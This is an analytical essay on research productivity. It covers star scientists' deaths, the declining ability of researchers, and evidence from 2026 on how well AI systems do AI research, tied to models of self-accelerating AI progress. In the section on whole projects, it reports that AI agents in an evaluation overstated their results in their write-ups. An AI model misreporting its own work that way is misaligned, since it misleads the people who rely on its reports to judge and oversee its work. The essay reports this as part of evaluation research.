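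When a productive immunologist died, coauthors lost about 12% of their quality-weighted output, not counting papers written with the immunologist. *Superstar Extinction* found a loss of about 5% on a similar basis, so this result broadly confirms it in a single discipline. But the loss depended on whether the immunologist had also been helpful. The table gives the change in coauthors' output, relative to the change for coauthors of immunologists who were neither especially productive nor especially helpful.

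| | Productive | Average productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −16% | −14% |
| Average helpfulness | no clear change | (baseline) |

These are averages over all the years after a death. The coauthors kept publishing as many papers as the baseline group, but in less frequently cited journals. The decline also depended on the kind of help they lost. It was about 15% after the death of someone known for criticism and advice, and about 10% after the death of someone known for supplying cells or antibodies. Losing someone known for routine technical assistance had no clear effect.

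The result for productive but unhelpful immunologists rests on only 17 of them. Oettl's analysis also treats each of their coauthors as separate evidence, although all of one immunologist's coauthors experienced the same death.

Even the loss of an ordinary colleague can do lasting harm. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used tax and patent records to study 4,714 American inventors who had died at 60 or younger. It compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 co-inventors of living inventors, who were matched to the dead inventors by age and number of patent applications. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned about 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

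Few of the dead inventors were stars. They had applied for 2.5 patents on average, while the survivors had applied for about 12, partly because prolific inventors have more partners to lose. The loss was greatest for pairs who had worked together a lot, and much of it was inventions they would have made together. Jaravel and colleagues found that disruption at the dead inventor's firm couldn't explain the loss. They think partners gradually learn how to work with each other, and that a survivor has to start again with somebody new. Losing an unusually accomplished inventor mattered more, but such cases didn't account for the average loss.

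*Superstar Extinction* suggests that the deaths of undistinguished coauthors wouldn't produce effects similar in size to those of a star's death, yet the deaths of ordinary inventors did. This makes the loss of a star harder to interpret. The two losses may be of different kinds. Most of the life scientists had stopped writing papers with their star years earlier, so they had little shared routine left to lose, whereas the inventors lost an active partner.

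### When a department loses its professors

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities. The dismissals had nothing to do with the quality of their research, so Waldinger could use them much as others have used deaths. His 2010 study found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse when their departments lost good professors. But according to Oettl, Waldinger's 2012 study found no such effect on the scientists who kept their jobs, even those in the same department and specialty as the people who had gone.

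*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies), while losing 10% of its physical capital lowered it by 0.05. The dismissals continued to reduce output after the effect of the bombing had faded. Waldinger told Clarivate, a company that tracks scientific citations, that the dismissals "effectively killed departments".

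A department that loses professors also loses their output, so it can decline even if those who remain work as well as before. But universities can hire replacements, so this doesn't explain why the decline lasted. The reason may be that losing stars makes it harder to recruit good people. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) studied evolutionary biology departments that hired a star. Existing members didn't become more productive overall, because losses among some of them offset gains among those who worked in related areas. The main benefit was that the department recruited better people afterward, especially at mid-ranked universities.

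An AI company doesn't need a good reputation to recruit more copies of its own model, so this part of a star's value wouldn't apply to automated researchers. The German results also don't show that researchers matter four times as much as chips. The dismissals may have had a longer effect partly because a good professor is harder to replace than a building, whereas an AI company can start another copy of a researcher almost at once but may wait years for more chips.

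Stars can also arrive in large numbers, as when many Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, some of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers became less productive. The newcomers made up for the lost output, but there was little sign that they raised the total output of American mathematics much. This is probably the closest human parallel to a sudden influx of AI researchers. Jobs and journal space may have limited output in mathematics, and having a fixed stock of chips for experiments could similarly limit AI research.

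### The star and the stand-in

Models of AI research need an estimate of how much better the best researchers are than the median one, which studies of stars' deaths can't provide directly. Both studies of life scientists can leave out the star's own papers, so they measure the star's effect on other people, and they do so while plenty of other good scientists are available to take over.

Suppose a laboratory can pursue one idea a year and always chooses the best one available. Its best researcher has ideas worth 10, the second best has ideas worth 9, and everyone else has ideas worth 1. If the best researcher dies, the laboratory's progress falls by 10%, from 10 to 9, even though that researcher was ten times as good as the median one. The loss measures only how much better the best researcher was than the replacement.

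Copies of the star wouldn't necessarily be worth ten times as much as the present staff, either. If they replaced everybody but the laboratory could still pursue only one idea, it would still have an idea worth 10 and gain nothing. If it had enough chips to pursue a hundred ideas, it would gain a great deal, provided the copies didn't all suggest the same one. The effect of removing one person from a large field doesn't show which case applies.

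In the study of fields, the number of NIH grants changed much as the number of papers did, falling by 23% for collaborators and rising by 12% for everyone else. A field that keeps its funding can keep publishing, so steady output doesn't prove that the star was easy to replace. Citations have a similar weakness as evidence, because the study ranks papers against others from the same year, and a discovery that helped all of biology would raise the comparison fields too.

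Studies of star deaths also miss what the star had already passed on, such as methods that coauthors still know. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge in *Superstar Extinction* that a full account would have to include the benefits to the field while the star was alive.

### What lost stars suggest about AI researchers

Someone who expects better AI researchers to make a large difference can point out that coauthors never made up for the loss of a star, even though they had seldom worked with the star in recent years and could look for help elsewhere. Coauthors whose subjects were closer to the star's lost more, which suggests that they had relied on the star's ideas. In immunology, the most valuable help was criticism and advice. A human star has time to advise only a few people, but a company could have a copy of its best AI system review every experiment. If occasional contact with a star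 accounts for 5% of a scientist's output, constant access to a better adviser could add far more.

The opposing case rests mainly on what happened to whole fields. When a field lost a scientist from the top 5%, other people filled the gap by publishing more papers, including more of the most cited ones. If nobody else could do what these stars did, their fields should have shrunk. Losing a helpful scientist of average productivity hurt colleagues about as much as losing a helpful star, and losing an ordinary inventor also did lasting harm. Some of a colleague's value therefore comes from generosity or a shared history, which have little to do with research ability.

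The outsiders improved the dead star's field because they brought ideas from elsewhere. A company that relies on copies of a single AI model has a further problem, because the copies may include no such outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues also expect insiders to take over more often where research needs expensive, specialized equipment. Research on leading AI models is a clear example, because few organizations have enough chips to do it.

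On balance, the evidence from fields gives good reason to doubt that one more researcher at the level of today's stars would speed up a large field very much. It is a much weaker guide to the effect of AI that is better than any human, because no one could take the place of such a system. In the laboratory example, a researcher with ideas worth 100 would raise progress tenfold, and losing that researcher would cut progress by 90%. None of the deaths in these studies removed anyone like that. The stars came from the top 5% of life scientists, while the AI Futures Model defines its top researcher as one in a thousand.

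An AI company could run a cleaner test by replacing its best model with the previous one in randomly chosen research teams for a few months, while leaving their chips and staff unchanged. Unlike a scientist's death, this would remove every copy of the best model from those teams at once, and the company could count the teams' entire output. The result would depend on how good the previous model was, so the company would need to repeat the test with several older models to see how quickly research slows as quality falls.

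## Whether falling research productivity reflects weaker researchers

Between 1960 and 2017, the share of American workers who did research rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the most able candidates were already in research in 1960, those who joined later were probably weaker on average. Progress per researcher would then have fallen even if ideas had not become harder to find, and estimates of β that count every researcher equally would be too high.

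Suppose a country has six researchers with an ability of 10 each and later adds eight with an ability of 4 each. The number of researchers rises by 133%, but their total ability rises by only 53%, from 60 to 92. If progress also rises by 53%, the shortfall comes from the new researchers' lower ability, but an economist who expected 133% might conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how much the average ability of researchers in the United States has fallen as a larger share of people have gone into research. The paper distinguishes this dilution from the parallelization penalty. If a country's population doubles and the same share of people do research, the researchers may duplicate each other's work more, but their average ability stays the same. Dilution happens only while the share is rising,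 so it can't slow growth forever.

### More graduates, not keener ones

In Ekerdt and Wu's model, people differ in three abilities: one useful in any graduate job, one specific to research, and one specific to other graduate work. Each person decides whether college is worth the cost. Graduates then choose between research and other work based on the pay and how much they like the job.

Whether expanding research lowers researchers' average ability depends on the people for whom research and other work are a close choice. Ekerdt and Wu studied them using a survey that followed the same graduates for several years. About 24% of researchers left research between one survey round and the next, two or three years later. Those who left had earned about 8% less than those who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had earned about 20% more than those who remained in other work. People close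 to switching therefore seem to be weaker than the average researcher but stronger than the average graduate outside research.

Research expanded because graduates grew from about 10% of the labor force to 37%. The share of graduates working in research fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%, which slightly raised researchers' average ability in the model.

Pay became more unequal both among researchers and among other graduates, and Ekerdt and Wu use this to infer how much weaker the additional graduates were. If only a narrow elite goes to college, graduates should earn fairly similar amounts, and their earnings should spread out as college opens to a wider range of people.

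In their 2024 draft, Ekerdt and Wu estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017. In the appendix to the accepted version, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. The yearly rate is about the same, since the newer estimate covers four more years.

In the 2024 draft, the share of workers in research more than doubled, but their average ability nearly halved, so total research ability per worker rose by only about 17%. The draft's estimates imply that the additional graduates were, on average, only about 30% as able as the kind of people who already went to college in 1960.

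### What happens to β

A fall of 48.9% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, since ln(0.511)/57 is −0.012. The draft's text gives 0.86%, which is 48.9 divided by 57 and ignores compounding. Its values of β match the correct rate, so the error doesn't affect the main result.

According to the draft, the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year. Subtracting 1.2% leaves 1.4% for research input adjusted for ability. With λ = 1, β is the growth rate of research input divided by that of technology. If productivity grows by 1.5% a year, Ekerdt and Wu's example, then

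β without the adjustment = 2.6/1.5 ≈ 1.7

β with the adjustment = 1.4/1.5 ≈ 0.9

Long-run growth in these models is inversely proportional to β, so the predicted rate rises by a factor of about 1.85, from 0.58% to 1.08% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. If the number and ability of researchers stayed constant instead, a growth rate of 1% would take about 108 years to halve, rather than 58.

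The figure of 2.6% is hard to reconcile with the draft's report that the number of researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017. That would be 3.1% a year, and the predicted growth rate would rise by a factor of only about 1.6. The newer abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* makes a weaker claim about growth, mentioning "substantial upward revisions" without giving a factor. It concludes that research productivity has declined half as much as earlier work found.

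The table shows how β and the returns to research, r, depend on these inputs, assuming that λ = 1 and that ability fell by 1.2% a year.

| Growth in researchers | Growth in productivity | β, unadjusted | β, adjusted | r, unadjusted | r, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 3.1% | 1.5% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.6% | 1.0% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

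The adjustment matters in every row, but it lifts r above 1 only in the first. In the last row, which starts close to the β of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy, r stays well below 1.

### Is pay a good measure of research ability?

The estimate depends on why graduates' pay became more unequal. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the whole increase to a wider range of ability. But computers or global markets might have raised the pay of the ablest graduates relative to the rest, with no change in who went to college. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less. Ekerdt and Wu considered subtracting that increase but decided against it because they think it mostly reflects factors specific to those jobs. They acknowledge the assumption and say it could make the estimate too high or too low.

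The estimated fall in ability is sensitive to small errors in the increase in inequality to be explained. According to the 2026 appendix, if that increase were 1% smaller for both researchers and other graduates, the estimated fall would be about 1.5% smaller. If a tenth of the increase had nothing to do with ability, the fall would therefore be roughly 45% instead of 52.6%. The comparison of people who changed jobs has very little effect on the result.

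The 2024 model also fits researchers' pay in 1960 badly. The variance of log pay was 0.204 in the data but 0.345 in the model. Ekerdt and Wu suggest that the data understate inequality because they leave out some of the highest earnings. If that doesn't explain the gap, the model exaggerates how much researchers differed in 1960.

Some evidence that researchers have become weaker doesn't rely on pay. In two national surveys of young Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997, those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied test scores in the later survey, while everyone else's scores showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a study of Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after a 2002 policy expanded enrollment. Both results support the direction of the estimate, but neither shows that average research ability halved.

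Adjusting pay for gender and race gives a fall of 52.5%, almost the same as before. Pay inequality also increased by a similar amount among researchers aged 35 or under, so the increase doesn't just reflect older researchers being paid for past successes.

Immigration makes more difference to the estimate. The estimated fall since 1970 is 37.6% if immigrants and people born in the United States have the same average ability, and 31.7% if all differences between the two groups in pay and choice of work reflect ability. Ekerdt and Wu consider the second assumption implausible, because it would put the average immigrant at the 95th percentile of research ability among people born in the country. Still, both figures imply a slower decline, of about 0.9% and 0.7% a year.

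None of these checks can show how pay translates into discoveries. In the model, a person who would earn twice as much in research is twice as useful there, and everyone's contributions are added together. If a few exceptional people make most of the progress, the newcomers added even less than the model implies, and β should fall further. But if research talent has little to do with what makes graduates well paid, the newcomers may have been nearly as good as their predecessors. The professors whom Bertolotti and colleagues surveyed differed far more in productivity than people usually do in salary, which gives some support to the first possibility.

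### Dividing by wages doesn't remove the problem

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of college-educated men, so their measure already adjusts for pay differences between researchers in the same year. But Ekerdt and Wu point out that this wage reflects the average ability of graduates, which has changed over time.

In this invented example, every unit of ability costs $100,000 a year, and graduates in general become less able at the same rate as researchers.

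| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 |
| Average ability | 2 | 1 |
| Average pay of researchers and other graduates | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Research spending | $20 million | $20 million |
| Spending divided by average pay | 100 | 200 |
| Spending divided by the cost of a unit of ability | 200 | 200 |

Total research ability hasn't changed, but dividing spending by average pay makes research effort appear to double. Correcting for this requires knowing the cost of a unit of ability, which the average wage doesn't show. In practice, Ekerdt and Wu's count of researchers rises much like Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort, which is what we would expect if dividing by wages had removed little of the dilution of ability.

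A rival claim is that research productivity hasn't fallen at all. According to a summary by the Economic Innovation Group, a study by Fort and coauthors of more than four decades of data on American businesses found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as they used to. Researchers could still have become weaker, because weaker researchers also cost less. But if patents are a good measure of ideas, the finding makes it unlikely that ideas have become harder to find.

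### The burden of knowledge

Researchers could also be getting less done because they have more to learn. Benjamin Jones made this argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study longer to reach the frontier or specialize more narrowly. Longer study leaves fewer years for research, and specialists depend more on teams. Jones found that American inventors were making their first inventions later, specializing more and working in larger teams.

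On this view, an inventor born in 1980 could be as talented as one born in 1930 and still achieve less. The burden grows as technology advances, so economists should include it in β rather than subtract it as they might subtract dilution.

Patent data are consistent with both explanations. Ekerdt and Wu compared inventors by the decade of their first patent, using only patents from the first ten years of each career. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. This could reflect lower ability, but inventors who started later also had less experience in any given year, and Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the effect of experience may change when there is more to learn.

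The test scores help separate the explanations, because most people take such tests before they have learned much about their field. Drawing future scientists from a wider group would lower their scores, but a growing burden of knowledge wouldn't. But dilution doesn't obviously explain why inventors start later and work in larger teams. Both have probably happened, and the evidence isn't good enough to show how much of the decline each caused.

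### What carries over to AI

A country that wants more human researchers has to recruit people who would otherwise have done something else, and they may be less able than its existing researchers. An AI company can double its number of AI researchers by running twice as many equally able copies of the same model. Average ability would fall only if the company used a cheaper, weaker model for the additional researchers.

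The burden of knowledge should also be smaller for AI, because every copy starts with what the model has already learned. Training may get more expensive as there is more to learn, but the company doesn't have to repeat it for each copy.

A β estimated from human headcounts therefore probably makes AI research look too difficult. The same could be true of a λ estimated by comparing large and small groups of human researchers. If the larger groups contained weaker people, some of the apparent loss from crowding was due to their lower quality. But discoveries that have become harder even for equally able and well-trained researchers will be harder for AI too.

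However, Ekerdt and Wu's lower β provides little direct evidence about AI software, because it concerns the productivity of the whole US economy and β varies widely between industries. Davidson and Houlden based their r of 1.2 on image recognition. Adjusting it would require knowing how the average ability of AI researchers has changed, which a study of all American scientists and engineers can't show.

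The same rate of dilution would also matter less in a fast-growing field. Suppose the number of AI researchers grew by 20% a year while their average ability fell by 1.2%. Research input would still have grown by almost 19% a year, so r would rise by only about 6%, from 1.2 to just under 1.3. Dilution might have been faster, because a field that grows so quickly can't be very selective. But rising pay and prestige may also have attracted unusually able people from physics, mathematics and other parts of computer science. If the newcomers were better than the people already there, the estimate of r should be adjusted down instead.

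## How good AI systems are at research so far

The AI Futures Model uses AI's progress at other skills to estimate how quickly AI gains research taste. In 2026, several groups tested AI on research itself, and the results varied widely by type of research. AI made progress on hundreds of open mathematics problems, but the best model was only slightly better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

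### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write groups of AI safety proposals, with all the proposals in a group answering the same question. Experienced safety researchers rated every proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only the ratings that researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

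A model reads both proposals in a pair and predicts which one the researchers preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would give, although both were among the leading models on other tests. Human researchers agreed with the ratings an estimated 77% of the time when the two scores in a pair came from different people. Agreement was 83% when the same person had rated both proposals, but only 50 pairs allow that comparison.

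With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 is probably worse than the researchers and may be no better than chance. A gradual improvement from one model to the next would be too small to detect. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 pairs.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, choosing correctly 69% of the time. If those are part of the 92, it chose correctly in only about 4 of the remaining 18, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question. If so, some of the gap comes from a tendency that training might correct fairly easily.

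TASTE measures only quality, since running a model faster wouldn't change its choices. It measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded, so a model with better judgment than the researchers could also score badly. Agreement among the researchers themselves was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering. If experts disagree this often about which proposals are good, it is hard to put much trust in a survey that asked 12 of them how much better the best researchers are at choosing experiments.

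Another test used citations instead of expert opinion. It covered 38 papers from early 2024 about training language models by trial and error, ranked by how quickly they gathered citations over their first 15 months. Models read a summary of each paper's main idea and repeatedly picked the more promising of two. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, leading models in late 2025, all did about equally badly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking, but those sections often discuss how well the idea worked.

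Predicting citations is a weak measure of taste because citations also depend on how famous the authors are and how fashionable the topic is. Studies of star scientists have the same problem. The designers also had no human scores for comparison, so perhaps nobody can predict citations from a summary.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, a task close to its own daily work, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

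### Whole projects

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI agents tried to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented technique that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes during training. The agents had never seen the technique and had to find their own method that improved training as much, using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

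The 15% doesn't mean that an AI researcher is worth 15% of a human one. Epoch AI chose a published success, and plenty of human teams must have tried to improve training in the same period without finding anything as good. A fairer comparison would give the same problem and budget to several human teams and count their failures too.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents less guidance about what success would look like. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished human papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The people who wrote the human papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

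*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes what went wrong, based on over 100 hours the team spent reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. They also finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

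This looks like a shortage of quality rather than of speed or numbers, since a faster agent would only have given up sooner. The agents failed in the same way with a second model and different software. That weakens one essay reader's suspicion that the fault lay in the software around the model, which decides when to review work and when to stop exploring.

Two papers are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They recruited coauthors who disagreed with them, and the coauthors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on early decisions.

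AI systems have done better on ordinary office research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on Epoch AI's recurring work, such as making graphics and planning projects. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

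### Longer and longer tasks

The best-known evidence of rapid improvement is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization estimates this time for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from it.

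A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, which is one part of quality, but not how fast the model works. A model with a 27-hour horizon may take one hour or 40 to finish a task that takes a person 27 hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually do at least as well as the skilled people METR tested.

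The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those estimates could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

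*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the early part of the trend overstates AI's progress, but this problem mostly disappears at the task lengths that matter now.

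A bigger worry is that METR's tasks may not resemble research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon was growing more slowly than the extrapolation.

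The comparison is a little unfair to AI because employees may give agents vaguer instructions than METR does and may step in before an agent has failed. Still, vague instructions are normal in research.

### At work in AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

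A second report followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed tasks without any help:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures come closest to measuring how well AI systems do real research work, and they rose quickly. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole increase. The success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

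The number of agents at work has probably grown even faster. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar pace over a longer period. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of agents, because researchers also switched to more expensive models.

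OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, with median values, the first loss would slow progress by 16% and the second by 14%, which implies that the agents speed up research by about 20% or 17%. The two answers nearly agree, which is reassuring, but both are guesses about a hypothetical choice.

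Estimates from Anthropic are much higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that no outside group had seen. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

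Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a moderate rise in AI's general ability has produced far more quality-adjusted research labor than he expected. He may be right, but quality-adjusted labor combines how good the agents are with how many are running. If Anthropic's use of agents grew roughly as OpenAI's did, much of the extra labor came from running more agents. Researchers presumably run so many partly because the agents have improved, but a company can also run more by buying more chips.

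A randomized test avoids this problem by giving different models to people doing the same work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result combines quality and speed, because participants could have benefited from better suggestions or from getting them sooner.

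This is also close to the measurement Cunningham and colleagues need. A 1.8-fold gain would meet their threshold of 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index if Fable 5 scored no more than about four points above Opus 4.6. But the participants had a clear target, since a script's running time is easy to measure. The gain might be much smaller on questions like those Kirgis and colleagues chose.

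### When a computer can check the answer

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project notes in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error.

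The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. A human mathematician who spent a career on 4,000 problems would need excellent judgment about which ones to attempt. The model didn't need that judgment, because OpenAI could run it on all of them and discard the failures. People had also already judged these problems worth solving. The results therefore show very high quality at finding proofs, but they show little about the model's ability to choose a question.

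Checking can replace judgment within a single project too. If an agent's ideas each have a 2% chance of working, and a quick test shows which ones do, 100 independent ideas give an 87% chance of at least one success. Without the test, the agent has to pick one idea, and its chance of success is still 2% unless it can judge which ideas are promising.

The earlier pool of experiments shows how much this matters. Suppose again that one standard deviation is a factor of 3 in value. The table compares the typical value of the idea an agent selects with the value of the median idea, for agents that can tell the better of two random ideas 60%, 77% or 100% of the time. The 60% and 77% figures are the TASTE scores for Fable 5 and human researchers. They are only illustrative here, because TASTE's pairs are unusually clear cases.

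| Ideas to choose from | Right 60% of the time | Right 77% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 8 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 24 | 65 |

The calculation assumes that the agent's errors follow a bell curve. Under this assumption, if the agent picks the better of two ideas a fraction *p* of the time, the correlation between its scores and the logarithm of the ideas' true value is sin(π(*p* − 0.5)). The correlation is 0.31 at 60% accuracy and 0.75 at 77%.

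Going from 10 ideas to 10,000 makes the selected idea 13 times as valuable with a perfect check, but only twice as valuable with 60% accuracy. To match a perfect check on 10 ideas, an agent with 77% accuracy needs about 30 ideas, and one with 60% accuracy needs more than a million. Extra copies of an agent are therefore a good substitute for judgment only where checking is easy.

AI developers can also train models on tasks with checkable answers by rewarding success automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Its measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so research taste may not have improved at the same rate.

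AI research contains both kinds of work. A kernel's speed can be measured directly, and *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that beat the best human-written kernel by more than 15%. The expert engineers who had set the task thought its strategy was similar to that of the best humans but "executed better". By contrast, Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, came out of original research by humans and shortened the NanoGPT speedrun by 21%. The two percentages are similar, but the idea behind Muon can also be useful for training other models, while a faster kernel mostly helps programs that use it.

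### One number for several skills

If an AI were 100 times as good as a person at the half of research that is easy to check, and half as good at the rest, the number of human researchers it counted as would depend on how much good work on one task makes up for bad work on another. The ordinary average of the two figures is about 50. The geometric average, which corresponds to Davidson and Houlden's way of combining inputs, is about 7. The harmonic average, which corresponds to Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks, is about 1.

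That makes it risky to extrapolate "AI quality". If the AI became 200 times as good at the checkable half and no better at the rest, its ordinary average would double but its harmonic average would hardly change. A chart of coding ability would show the improvement whichever average is used.

Which average is most accurate depends on how much checkable work can improve AI. The essay on Kirgis and colleagues' study argues that such work can make existing systems more efficient but won't lead to explosive progress. That seems too confident, since much of the literature defines A as this sort of efficiency. If companies can keep finding large efficiency gains by trying many ideas and measuring the results, the loop may depend less on taste than it does in the AI Futures Model.

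But where each test requires a large training run, a company can't test 10,000 ideas, so somebody still has to pick a few. For now, people do most of this picking. They set the directions, step in when agents go wrong and decide which results to believe, so the speed-ups reported by OpenAI and METR reflect AI execution combined with human judgment. A company that replaced those people with today's models would probably still code quickly but choose its research directions much less well. Forecasts that start from full automation therefore need an estimate of how good AI's judgment will be by then, which can't be inferred from the speed-ups so far.

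## Whether quality and speed stop the loop from stalling

The quality of AI's judgment on the day it takes over research affects how fast progress goes at first. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much the AI goes on improving, and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. One equation can hold all the views so far:

growth rate = k·N^(αλ)·V^α·Q·A^(−β)

N is the number of AI copies, V is their serial speed and Q is their quality, measured by its effect on the pace of research. If better judgment lets the same copies make progress twice as fast on the same chips, Q has doubled. Q therefore needs no exponent. Copies and speed have the exponent α because thinking is only part of what research needs, and copies also have λ because they interfere with each other. The constant k covers whatever stays the same, such as the stock of chips.

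Now suppose all three improve along with technology, so that N grows as A^n, V as A^v and Q as A^q. Progress accelerates when

αλn + αv + q > β

and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − αλn − αv − q) times as long as the one before. If the loop produces only more copies, in proportion to A, the condition shrinks to αλ > β, which is Davidson and Houlden's. If only research taste improves, it shrinks to q > β, the AI Futures Project's condition for a taste-only singularity.

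### One-time and continuing gains

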